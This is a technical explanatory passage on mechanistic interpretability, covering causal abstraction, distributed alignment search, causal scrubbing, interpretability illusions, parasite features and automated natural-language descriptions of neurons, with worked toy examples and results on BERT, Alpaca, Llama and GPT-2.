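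They tested one intermediate variable at a time, such as the relation between the two object phrases. For each variable, they took 1,000 examples that the network got right and swapped activations between all one million ordered pairs. They looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap, in both directions, had the predicted effect. At least one swap in the set had to change the predicted answer, so a location with no influence on the output couldn't pass. For almost every variable, BERT had a location that passed on a substantial set of examples, but the sets for the BiLSTM were much smaller. The best location for the object phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the first sentence's object adjective.

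Two things weaken this result. The researchers picked each set of examples after seeing which swaps worked, so the explanation covers only those examples, as they acknowledge. BERT was also trained directly on the intermediate relations, because the training data included labelled pairs of phrases as well as whole sentences. Without the phrase pairs, its test accuracy fell to 54.51%. The swaps are evidence that BERT uses these relations when judging whole sentences, but not that it learned them without direct training.

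The study also shows that swaps can test whether a network uses the information a probe finds. Probes could read the relation between the object phrases from nearly every location the researchers tried, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. The paper's appendix gives an extreme case, a small network that adds three numbers. One neuron holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the third number, and another holds the total. The output depends only on this last neuron, so a probe can read the partial sum perfectly from the first neuron even though no swap there can change the answer.

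### Learning where a variable is

These early searches tried one group of neurons after another. A large network has far too many groups to try, and a variable may be spread over neurons that also carry other variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) addressed both problems with distributed alignment search (DAS).

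Their first example is a network that computes "a and b", where each input is 1 for true or 0 for false. It has two hidden neurons:

- h₁ = 0.94a − 0.34b
- h₂ = 0.34a + 0.94b

The network answers True if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. An intervention shows that h₁ does not stand for a. The base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing a in the base with the source's value gives "1 and 1", so the high-level model predicts True. Replacing h₁ in the base with the source's value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers False.

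The network does keep a and b apart, but its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron holds a mixture of the two. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees recovers a as the first coordinate and b as the second. Swapping the first coordinate turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), and rotating forward again gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The sum is now 1.88, and the network outputs True.

DAS does the same in spaces with many dimensions. It multiplies the activations of the base and the source by a rotation matrix R, copies some of the rotated coordinates from the source to the base, and rotates the result back. With h_b and h_s for the two lists of activations, the new activations are

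h_new = R⁻¹(K R h_b + M R h_s)

where M keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero, and K does the reverse. These coordinates span a subspace, a flat region of activation space that need not line up with any neuron.

The algorithm finds R by training. The network and the high-level model stay frozen, and only R changes, to make this sum as small as possible:

Loss(R) = Σ CE(network's output after the swap, high-level model's output after the swap)

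The sum runs over pairs of base and source inputs. CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives high probability to the answer the high-level model predicts. A researcher still has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates by hand. Using a rotation also assumes that variables occupy flat subspaces, in line with the linear representation hypothesis.

Geiger and colleagues then trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality, using random lists of numbers as objects. With DAS, the algorithm with Y₁ and Y₂ reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, compared with 0.60 for the best alignment found by searching through groups of neurons. In the third layer, its IIA with DAS was close to 0.50, the level of guessing, presumably because the network had already combined the two comparisons. Another algorithm, which stores the first object and leaves all comparisons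 to the end, gives the right answer to every input, but it failed the DAS test, with an IIA of only about 0.50 in the first layer.

In a second experiment, BERT judged pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The high-level model has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word implies the second, as "taxi" implies "car". DAS again found a perfect alignment. But a second rotation, trained inside the subspace for the relation between the words, split it into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace therefore stored the two words themselves rather than the relation between them. The same check on the shape task failed to find the first object inside the subspace for Y₁, so that network did represent whether the objects matched. All of these scores come from the swaps used to train the rotations.

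### Alpaca and the price range

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, took the method to Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters that follows instructions. They extended DAS so that it also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Four algorithms would solve the task perfectly, so its answers alone could not show which one it used:

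| High-level model | Intermediate variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and whether the price is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits together | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

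A random, untrained rotation already scores about 0.60, so a score of 0.72 is weaker than it looks. On a scale where the random rotation is 0 and Alpaca's own accuracy is 1, the models with boundaries score a little above 1 and the other two score between 0.4 and 0.5. A score above 1 is possible because a swap sometimes changes Alpaca's answer from wrong to right. The first two models are compatible, since the left boundary is one half of the pair.

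The researchers located the boundary variables around layer 10, shortly after the price in the prompt. Each variable took up only 5–10% of the coordinates there. An alignment trained on prices from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars also worked for prices from 2.51 to 5.51 dollars, with an IIA of 0.95. Alignments reached an IIA of 0.83 when irrelevant text came before the instruction, and when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". These transfers are stronger evidence than the original scores. A training procedure that adjusts 16.8 million numbers might fit accidental patterns in its data, but those patterns would be unlikely to hold for new prices and answer words.

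On 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the model with two boundaries still had an IIA of 0.71, which suggests that Alpaca uses the same mechanism when it fails. But this high-level model does not explain the failures, because its output is always correct. Explaining them would require a rule for when a comparison goes wrong.

Wu and colleagues think an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. Later work such as *Parasite Features* (2026) describes passing the test through spurious pathways. A low score doesn't prove that a variable is absent, because the network may represent it in a form that no rotation can isolate, or the researchers may not have thought of the right algorithm. Researchers still use the method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, combines a learned rotation with IIA to argue that a Llama model handles cyclic concepts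 with ordinary base-10 addition.

### Causal scrubbing

Researchers usually use interchange interventions to change the answer, whereas causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes only changes that should not affect it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes causal scrubbing as testing hypotheses with resampling interventions that preserve behaviour.

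In the shape network, suppose the left pair is a square and a pentagon. According to the hypothesis, later layers use the left four neurons only to tell whether the two shapes match. A researcher can therefore replace these activations with those from any other input whose left pair doesn't match, such as a triangle and a pentagon. The activations change from (0, 0.757, 0.824, 0) to (0.670, 0.634, 0, 0), but the answer should stay the same. For parts of the network that the hypothesis leaves out, the replacement can come from any input. The method works backwards from the output and chooses replacements for every connection. If performance drops, the hypothesis leaves out something the network uses or wrongly equates different activations.

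Causal scrubbing uses the high-level model only to determine which replacements are allowed, and never intervenes on it. As a result, it can accept a hypothesis that interchange interventions reject. For example, someone might claim that the left four neurons store all four shapes, that the right four do too, and that the output reads the right pair from the left neurons and the left pair from the right neurons. This model answers every input correctly, but it is wrong about the network, because the left neurons receive nothing from the right pair.

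Causal scrubbing allows a replacement only from an input that gives the variable the same value. The false hypothesis treats every detail of the input as relevant everywhere, so the variable's value is the entire input and each input can only replace itself. Nothing in the network changes, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score.

Interchange interventions show that the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose the base is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, for which the answer is False, and the source is square, pentagon, triangle, pentagon, for which the answer is True. After a swap of the left neurons, the hypothesis combines the base's left pair, which matches, with the source's right pair, which doesn't, and predicts False. The network instead combines the source's left pair with the base's right pair. Neither pair matches, so the network outputs True. The prediction is wrong whenever the base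 and the source have different answers, and the IIA over all swaps of the left neurons is 51%, about chance.

Causal scrubbing may uncover errors that interchange interventions miss, because it can draw a separate replacement for every path through the network and so mixes more inputs at once than swapping a few variables can. But it compares average performance before and after the replacements, so a worse result on one input can cancel a better result on another, whereas IIA counts each mismatch separately.

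### One framework, many possible scores

The 2025 journal paper presents causal abstraction as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. It treats many existing methods as special cases, including activation patching, circuit analysis, causal scrubbing, sparse autoencoders, DAS and steering (changing activations to push a model's behaviour in some direction). For each method, Geiger and colleagues describe a high-level model and the interventions that would test it.

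Causal abstraction can describe a circuit, such as the one for indirect object identification, with a high-level model that has only three variables: the input, the output and a switch. With the switch off, the high-level model gives the same output as the full network. Turning the switch on represents ablating everything outside the circuit, and the high-level model still gives the right name. If the network behaves the same way, the circuit is sufficient for the task. But the high-level model has no variable for which name occurs twice, so passing the test gives no evidence about how the circuit finds the answer.

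The framework also covers LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs for inputs close to a chosen example. In this case the high-level model has only an input and an output, and Geiger and colleagues say that comparing it with the network reveals nothing meaningful about the causal structure in between. Two methods can therefore both be causal abstraction in the paper's sense and still differ greatly in how much they explain. The common language helps because each method's user must write down which variables the explanation contains.

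It also gives a general definition of graded faithfulness, building on *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019):

S over i drawn from P of Sim(τ(L_i), H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the state of the network after intervention i, and H_ω(i) is the state of the high-level model after the matching intervention ω(i). Computing a number from this requires choosing Sim, P and S. Sim measures how similar or how far apart the two high-level states are, P determines how often each intervention occurs in the test, and S combines the individual results. For IIA, Sim is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't, P covers the interchange interventions, and S is the average.

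The choice of Sim and S can make the same explanation look good or bad. Suppose someone explains the toy addition network with a model that rounds both numbers down to a multiple of ten and adds them, and we round the network's answers down the same way before comparing them. For 47 + 38, the model gives 40 + 30 = 70, and the network's 85 becomes 80. The model is off by ten whenever the units digits carry, which happens in 45% of the sums, and is otherwise exactly right. If Sim is the distance between the answers and S is the average, the error is 4.5. If S is the maximum, as in the 2019 paper, the error is 10. Counting exact matches, as IIA does, gives a score of 55%.

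Geiger and colleagues let whoever needs the explanation decide how faithful it must be, and they suggest that safety may require perfect faithfulness on some kinds of input and less on others. For the toy network, someone who only wants a rough total could accept an average error of 4.5, but the engineer looking for the carry could not, because every one of this model's errors is a missing carry.

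## Can a causal abstraction pass its tests and still be wrong?

The rounding model's missing carries are easy to notice because each one shows up as a failed swap. An explanation with no failed swaps is harder to judge. Researchers have found cases with an IIA at or near 100% in which a rival explanation did equally well, the network did not use the supposed variable, or the network could not do the task.

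### Many perfect explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained a network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every possible circuit rather than rely on a search that might miss some.

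They ran each circuit on its own and kept those that answered every validation example correctly. They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate by dividing its activations into a range that counts as 0 and a range that counts as 1. They found 85 perfect circuits with 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

One neuron can be interpreted in several ways. Suppose it adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if activations of 1 and 2 both count as true, and AND if only 2 does.

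The researchers also searched the network for the variables of two algorithms for XOR:

- (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)
- (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

Two algorithms for XOR each had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% in the same network. There were 159 perfect ways of matching these two algorithms to groups of neurons. The researchers had counted 56 XOR algorithms of a suitable depth.

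Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. The researchers could not list every circuit in a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

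These totals exaggerate the disagreement. The researchers count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, and the OR and AND readings of the adding neuron are both partial descriptions of one sum. Allowing values other than 0 and 1 would merge some of these explanations. The result for the two algorithms is more troubling, because they differ on which intermediate steps the network computes, and IIA doesn't show which is right. Preferring the simplest explanation also left more than one candidate.

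One reply is that an explanation need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different quantities but predict the same experimental results. But that reply doesn't help anyone who wants to know which steps the XOR network takes.

### Swaps through a dormant direction

In the XOR network, each rival might still describe something the network really does. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described a different problem, which they called an interpretability illusion. A swap can produce the predicted answer through a route the network does not normally use.

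The toy addition network can show how this works. Suppose that one of its layers contains three numbers, (c, 0, c), where c is 1 if the sum has a carry and 0 otherwise. The later layers ignore the first number and work out the carry as

2 × second number + third number

In normal operation the second number is always 0, so the network gets the carry entirely from the third.

Suppose a researcher assigns the carry to the direction halfway between the first two numbers. The base has no carry, so its activations are (0, 0, 0), and the source has one, so its activations are (1, 0, 1). They differ by 1 in the first number and match in the second, so swapping along this direction adds 0.5 to each of the base's first two numbers. The new activations are (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the later layers compute 2 × 0.5 + 0 = 1. The answer rises by ten, as predicted. Swapping the base's value into the source gives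 (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the later layers compute 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0, also as predicted.

IIA is therefore 100%, even though the swap does not change the third number. The swap activates a normally dormant number, using information from a number that does not affect the later layers.

Makelov and colleagues had objected that the swap relies on the null space, the set of directions that later layers ignore. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had studied Alpaca's price comparisons, replied in 2024. (Geiger is also an author of the published version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.) According to the reply, as *Parasite Features* summarises it, a faithful representation may also lie partly in the null space. In the example, the network writes the carry into both the first and the third number. Swapping along the direction (1, 0, 1) would legitimately copy this whole pattern, including the part that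 later layers ignore.

The reply is right that using the null space does not make an explanation false. A better reason to suspect the illusory direction is that it produces (0.5, 0.5, 0), a state that no input produces, whereas the direction (1, 0, 1) leaves the network in a state it also reaches without intervention.

Wu and colleagues also defended the method as practical, because an alignment that relies on such a route still lets people predict and control the output. This is true of the toy network as long as people use the same swaps. But an engineer who wants to repair a faulty carry needs to change the third number, and the alignment points to the first two.

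### Any algorithm in any network

The alignment maps in these examples are simple, because DAS only rotates the activations. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function, meaning one that gives every list of activations its own new coordinates. They proved that some such map gives a perfect score for any network and any algorithm for its task under five conditions:

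1. The inputs are countable, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it without a tie.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
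5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

These conditions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues prove that untrained transformers almost surely meet the second, if one ignores numerical rounding. The third can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice.

The map in the proof resembles a lookup table. It relabels the states that the network reaches by itself so that any one new coordinate identifies the whole state, and therefore the value of every variable in the algorithm. This is possible because there are only countably many such states, while a coordinate can take uncountably many values.

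A swap usually produces a new combination of coordinates from different inputs. The map can translate this combination back into any unused activations, so the proof uses ones that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. For example, putting the carry from 47 + 38 into 42 + 31 should give 83. The map could translate this combination into activations very close to those for 45 + 38, which the network already turns into 83. A network that had memorised all 8,100 sums would pass this test without carrying. Because the predicted answers are built into the map, their agreement with the network's answers is no evidence about how the network adds.

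The theorem establishes only that such a map exists, not that training could find it from a limited number of examples or that a map found this way would work on new inputs. To study maps that training can find, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a small reversible neural network.

They first returned to hierarchical equality, the task of comparing two pairs of objects. With rotations, the IIA for the algorithm with two comparisons fell sharply in the network's third layer, as in the original DAS study, but with the non-linear map it was nearly perfect in every layer. The scores therefore no longer showed where the network makes the comparisons. Even when the network's weights were random, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

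Only the algorithm that stores the first object stayed at about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues found that the activations did seem to contain the object. They suspect that their map was too small to use it, which would mean that a map can exist without being easy to learn.

They also tested indirect object identification on Pythia, a family of open language models. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps had an IIA of 100% on untrained Pythia models of every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem does not cover these cases, because an untrained model does not solve the task and so breaks the fifth condition. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers had a nearly perfect score throughout the model's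 training. A linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to the eight-layer map's score only at the end.

An untrained model has not learned which name to choose, so the map must have learned much of the task itself. Researchers earlier had the same worry about probes, because a powerful probe can learn to compute a property that the network doesn't represent in any useful way. They never settled how complex a probe may be. Sutter and colleagues see the same difficulty with maps and call it the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that a network represents non-linearly, but unrestricted maps can find variables that it doesn't have.

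### Parasite features

Choosing linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features*, of which Sutter is also a lead author, describes false explanations that linear maps can find. Such an explanation links a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some property, to a steering direction, which changes the output, although the two are unrelated in the network's own calculation.

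The paper's main example is a false rule of English grammar in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". A competent language model doesn't follow this rule, since it writes "is" after both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter".

Suppose that a layer of such a model has a number n, which is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, and that later layers use it to choose the verb. We now add a neuron g that is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. It has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. A reversible linear map can describe these two numbers with the coordinates g and n − g:

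| | g | n | n − g | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man …" | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| Source: "The woman …" | 1 | −1 | −2 | is |
| Base after swapping the first coordinate | 1 | 1 | 0 | are |

The swap copies g from the source and keeps the base's n − g, which is 0. Since g is now 1, n must also be 1, so the model writes "are". The false rule predicts this, although the model doesn't use gender to choose verbs.

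For a swap of one coordinate, the general formula is

h_new = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w

where h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and the source. The vector r is the direction along which the swap measures their difference, and w is the direction in which it changes the base. In the example, r measures only gender, while w changes gender and number together.

A rotation offers less freedom because it forces r and w to be the same direction. With a rotation of 45 degrees, the swap would raise n only from −1 to 0. For n to reach 1, the gender neuron would need values of −2 and 2. *Parasite Features* contains a proof for each type of map. Rotations can also produce parasite features, but the inputs must be further apart along the discriminative direction.

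Real models often already have a direction for gender, so this doesn't require an artificial neuron. The researchers trained maps that rotate the activations and then apply a linear map to two of the new coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, these maps made the subject's gender control the verb. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations alone did just as well, and both types of map raised the odds about twelvefold for the verb form that the false rule predicts.

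The gender rule is a harmless case because nobody would propose it as a serious explanation. But the researchers then studied how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, which it does with over 99% accuracy. An interpretability benchmark had suggested that the model might have a variable for the carry, but rotations had failed to find one. The more flexible map seemed to find it in layer 20. For example, the researchers could use the map to replace the carry in 27 + 64 with the lack of a carry in 18 + 11, which should change the answer from 91 to 81.

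Llama hardly needs the two-dimensional subspace that the map found. Removing it lowered accuracy on the sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence against the explanation, but not proof. The drop was slightly larger than for a typical random subspace, and other parts of a network can make up for an ablation, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

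The researchers also trained maps for deliberately false hypotheses, in which a carry should change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. Each map succeeded on at least 96.6% of swaps. No sensible method of addition adds 7 for a carry, so a high score for adding 10 is weak evidence of how Llama adds.

The layout of the subspace supports the same conclusion. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but the answer changed along the perpendicular diagonal. When the researchers trained the same type of map on the real rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, the two directions aligned, and each prompt was already in the region for its own verb form.

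Llama may still have a variable for the carry, perhaps in a non-linear form. But the reply to Makelov and colleagues is less convincing here than in the earlier dispute. Gender and verb number are separate properties in English, so no faithful representation would link them as the false rule does. Checking for unusual states may not help either, because the steering direction can be active when the network runs normally, and a swap can leave the network in a state it also reaches on other inputs.

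### Restricting the maps and testing new inputs

The simplest remedy is to allow only rotations. This would have prevented the result for the carry in Llama, and it removes most of the freedom that the lookup table depends on. But a search limited to rotations still found the false gender rule in GPT-2 Medium, and it can miss a real variable that is encoded non-linearly.

It is unclear how much linear maps miss. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model. They also note that much of the research looks only for linear representations, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that linear maps miss little. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the feature is linear. Otherwise, they see no way to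 avoid weighing accuracy against complexity.

Testing on new inputs is a better safeguard against maps that have learned a lookup table. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map for indirect object identification failed to generalise and had a low IIA. Their other maps had worked on new sentences, so it matters how different the test examples are from the training examples.

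Parasite features can pass such tests. In another *Parasite Features* experiment, the map made Llama judge the sentiment of a review by whether it was about entertainment or food, instead of by adjectives such as "wonderful" or "awful". The researchers trained the map on words such as "movie" and "dinner", then tested it on new adjectives and new topic words, such as "concert" and "breakfast". On average, the swaps still made the label predicted by the false rule about 37 times as likely relative to the other label. The map generalises because the topic of a review is a real property that new words share. The earlier transfer of Alpaca's alignment to new prices is therefore good evidence against an accidental fit, but doesn't rule out a parasite feature.

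As a stronger control, researchers could train the same type of map on several explanations they know to be false, and count only the amount by which the proposed explanation beats them. For the carry in Llama, every false number scored above 96%, so that margin would be less than four percentage points.

### What it takes to implement an algorithm

Philosophers raised a similar problem long before DAS. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that under a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical object implements almost any computation, because someone can always match the object's states to the computation's. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat the theorem of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger version of this argument.

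They propose that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after redescribing the system's variables. They present this as a necessary condition and leave open what else is needed. The theorem is therefore compatible with their account, but it shows that the account must exclude some redescriptions.

One of their examples of this difficulty is a circuit for hierarchical equality that stores whether the left pair matches and what the final answer is. Its output copies the stored answer. The circuit doesn't store whether the right pair matches, but we can infer this because the right pair matches exactly when the two stored values are equal. If we redescribe the stored values as the left and right comparisons, the algorithm that makes these comparisons separately is an abstraction of the circuit. Yet the output ignores the stored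 value for the left pair, and intervening on that comparison also requires changing how the circuit computes the final answer.

Geiger and colleagues use three conditions to decide when part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the part to be wrong. The artificial gender neuron meets the first condition but fails the second because nothing in the model uses it. The conditions explain what is wrong with a parasite feature, but researchers still need experiments such as ablation to find out what a real model uses.

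Geiger and colleagues argue that these questions are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. Prediction easily shows that the gender rule is wrong, because the rule fails on ordinary sentences about women. It is less useful for the carry, because the proposed algorithm gives the right answer to every sum. An explanation of the carry would have to predict something less obvious, such as which sums Llama gets wrong.

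### Sorting the inputs and certifying the score

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for the inputs on which an explanation works. They keep only inputs that the network gets right and link two of them if swaps in both directions have the predicted effect. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to such a group. The 2021 study of BERT's sentence comparisons also looked for groups of compatible examples, and the new method adds a test of whether the groups have a recognisable pattern.

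In one experiment, researchers trained a version of GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons. An alignment for the final answer had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.78 at an early location. It worked mostly on inputs where "A and B" was false, so the answer depended only on C. The location therefore held C rather than the whole answer. Repeating the procedure revealed the other variables and showed that the model computes "A and B" as a separate step. This ruled out the equivalent formula "(A or C) and (B or C)".

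The method also explained a mediocre score in Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. The model was given ten short statements, such as one about John filling a cup with beer, and answered a question about one of them. According to the hypothesis, the model finds the answer by storing the statement's position in the list. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of input pairs. The explanation held mainly for the first three statements and the last one. A classifier using SAE features could pick out new inputs on which the explanation had an IIA of 98%.

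However, a high score within a group can mean little. Li and colleagues also tested an alignment for the language spoken in a city. Its IIA was only 14.3% on new examples, but about 98% within a group of mostly English-speaking cities and within another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones. If both cities have the same language, the swap should leave the answer unchanged, so success shows only that the swap didn't disrupt the answer. The groups are useful here because they show that the alignment fails whenever the language should change.

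Sorting is therefore most useful for explanations that fail on some inputs. A parasite feature may work on nearly all inputs, so there would be no pattern of failures to find.

Statistical certificates for IIA, which Asiaee has proposed, also leave this problem open. They address the uncertainty that comes from testing only some of the possible swaps. A standard bound illustrates the idea. If a researcher draws n swaps independently at random, then with 95% confidence the true IIA differs from the measured one by at most

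√(ln 40 / 2n)

For 1,000 swaps this is about 4.3 percentage points. But the guarantee applies only to the kind of inputs and swaps the researcher sampled, and it holds for a parasite feature's high score just as it does for a real variable's.

### Stating the assumptions

Another proposal is to state identification assumptions, the conditions under which only one explanation could have produced the results. These might concern how a network represents its variables, how complex the alignment map is, or what stays fixed during an intervention. Joshi and colleagues already ask researchers to state what stays fixed when they claim that a part of a network is necessary.

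Stating an assumption lets other researchers check whether it is true. Méloux and colleagues warn that the assumptions needed for a unique explanation may be unrealistically strong. For example, a researcher who claimed that the subspace in layer 20 holds Llama's carry would have to assume that the direction separating sums with a carry from those without one is also the direction that changes the answer, but the two directions were perpendicular in that subspace.

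## How well do English descriptions of neurons and features predict what they do?

Causal abstraction starts with an algorithm and looks for its variables in the network. Someone with no algorithm in mind can start with a single neuron or feature instead, look at what activates it, and describe that in English. Large models have far too many components for people to describe by hand, so researchers have language models write the descriptions and usually grade them too. (Models that describe a whole list of activations at once are a separate development.)

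### From activations to a score

Researchers run the network on many texts and record the component's activation for each token. They show the texts with the highest activations to a language model, the explainer, which writes a short description. Another model, the simulator, gets only this description and some texts, and predicts the activation for each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the actual activations a and the predictions p:

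r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Suppose the explainer describes an invented neuron with the phrase "days of the week". The simulator predicts 10 for every day and 0 for everything else:

| Word | Context | Activation | Prediction |
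|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | "on Monday" | 8 | 10 |
| Friday | "on Friday" | 4 | 10 |
| river | "the river" | 0 | 0 |
| pizza | "a pizza" | 0 | 0 |
| Thursday | "Thursday is" | 0 | 10 |
| Google | "on Google" | 6 | 0 |

For the first four words, the averages are 3 and 5, and the score is 60 / √(44 × 100) = 0.90. Adding the last two words leaves the averages the same but lowers the score to 30 / √(62 × 150) = 0.31. So the description looks excellent or poor depending on which texts the researchers use.

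### From MILAN to GPT-2 XL

An early system of this kind, MILAN, described neurons in vision networks. Older methods picked labels from a fixed list of concepts or combined them into logical formulas, so they could not name anything that was missing from the list. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, represented each neuron by the 15 images that activated it most, with the relevant regions marked. MILAN then searched for the description d with the highest value of

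log p(d given E) − λ log p(d)

where E is the set of marked regions. The first term is high if a person would be likely to describe these regions with d. The second lowers the score of phrases that people would use for almost any neuron, and the constant λ, set to 0.2, controls by how much. Hernandez explains the reason in MIT CSAIL's *Demystifying machine-learning systems*: "dog" may be accurate for many neurons without being informative about any of them. To estimate the two probabilities, the researchers trained models on 60,000 human descriptions of about 20,000 neurons.

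MILAN's descriptions agreed with human descriptions better than labels from a fixed list did, but some were plainly wrong. MILAN described one neuron as detecting "noodle dishes", whereas a person saw yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects.

The descriptions were also good enough to help repair a classifier. Hernandez and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct label written in a corner, then tested it on pictures with random labels there. Deleting 13 neurons that MILAN had associated with text raised accuracy from 58.8% to 63.7%. Deleting neurons chosen without the descriptions raised it by less than one percentage point.

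Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) brought the approach to language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 describe and simulate all 307,200 neurons of the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), they used the top 20 of 50,000 texts for each neuron. More than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledges in its summary of the study that the vast majority scored poorly and that people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found an average score of 0.160 in a sample of 400 neurons. Scores were also lower in later layers and in larger models.

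Polysemantic neurons may have no short description, so Bills and colleagues also searched for directions in activation space that were easy to describe, by repeatedly writing a description and adjusting the direction to fit it. In layer 10, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons. The comparison favours the directions because the search was designed to raise their score.

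They also proposed a causal test, which replaces a neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions while the model runs. The score is

1 − (change in output with the predictions) / (change in output with the neuron's average)

so predictions that can stand in perfectly for the neuron score 1, and predictions no better than the average score 0. Because this is expensive to compute, the study relied mostly on correlation.

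### Reading a description as a claim

A correlation doesn't show which inputs a description gets wrong, or whether the model uses the neuron for the concept in question. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tests for each separately. Its observational test checks whether the neuron is active on all the inputs the description covers and no others. Its intervention test uses the interchange interventions of causal abstraction to check whether the concept affects the output through the neuron.

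For the observational test, they drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL with a simulation score of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large collection of texts for tokens that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fitted the description. They then calculated:

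- Precision: of the inputs that fit the description, the share that activate the neuron.
- Recall: of the inputs that activate the neuron, the share that fit the description.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. The neurons stayed inactive on about a third of the inputs their descriptions covered, and the descriptions missed half of the inputs that activated the neurons. These descriptions were among the best 0.6% of GPT-4's descriptions by its own scoring. They were still informative, since the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56 for the neurons they described and zero for randomly chosen ones. The test is strict in one respect, because it counts any activation above zero, however weak.

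The invented neuron in the table is based on one of the failures. GPT-4 described a neuron as "days of the week", but the neuron also responded to "Google" and "Facebook" after "on", and it did not respond to days without "on" before them. Another neuron, supposedly for small or minor changes, responded about as strongly to "major" and "enormous". Most of the inputs that activated a neuron but fell outside its description were unrelated to the description and similar to one another, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

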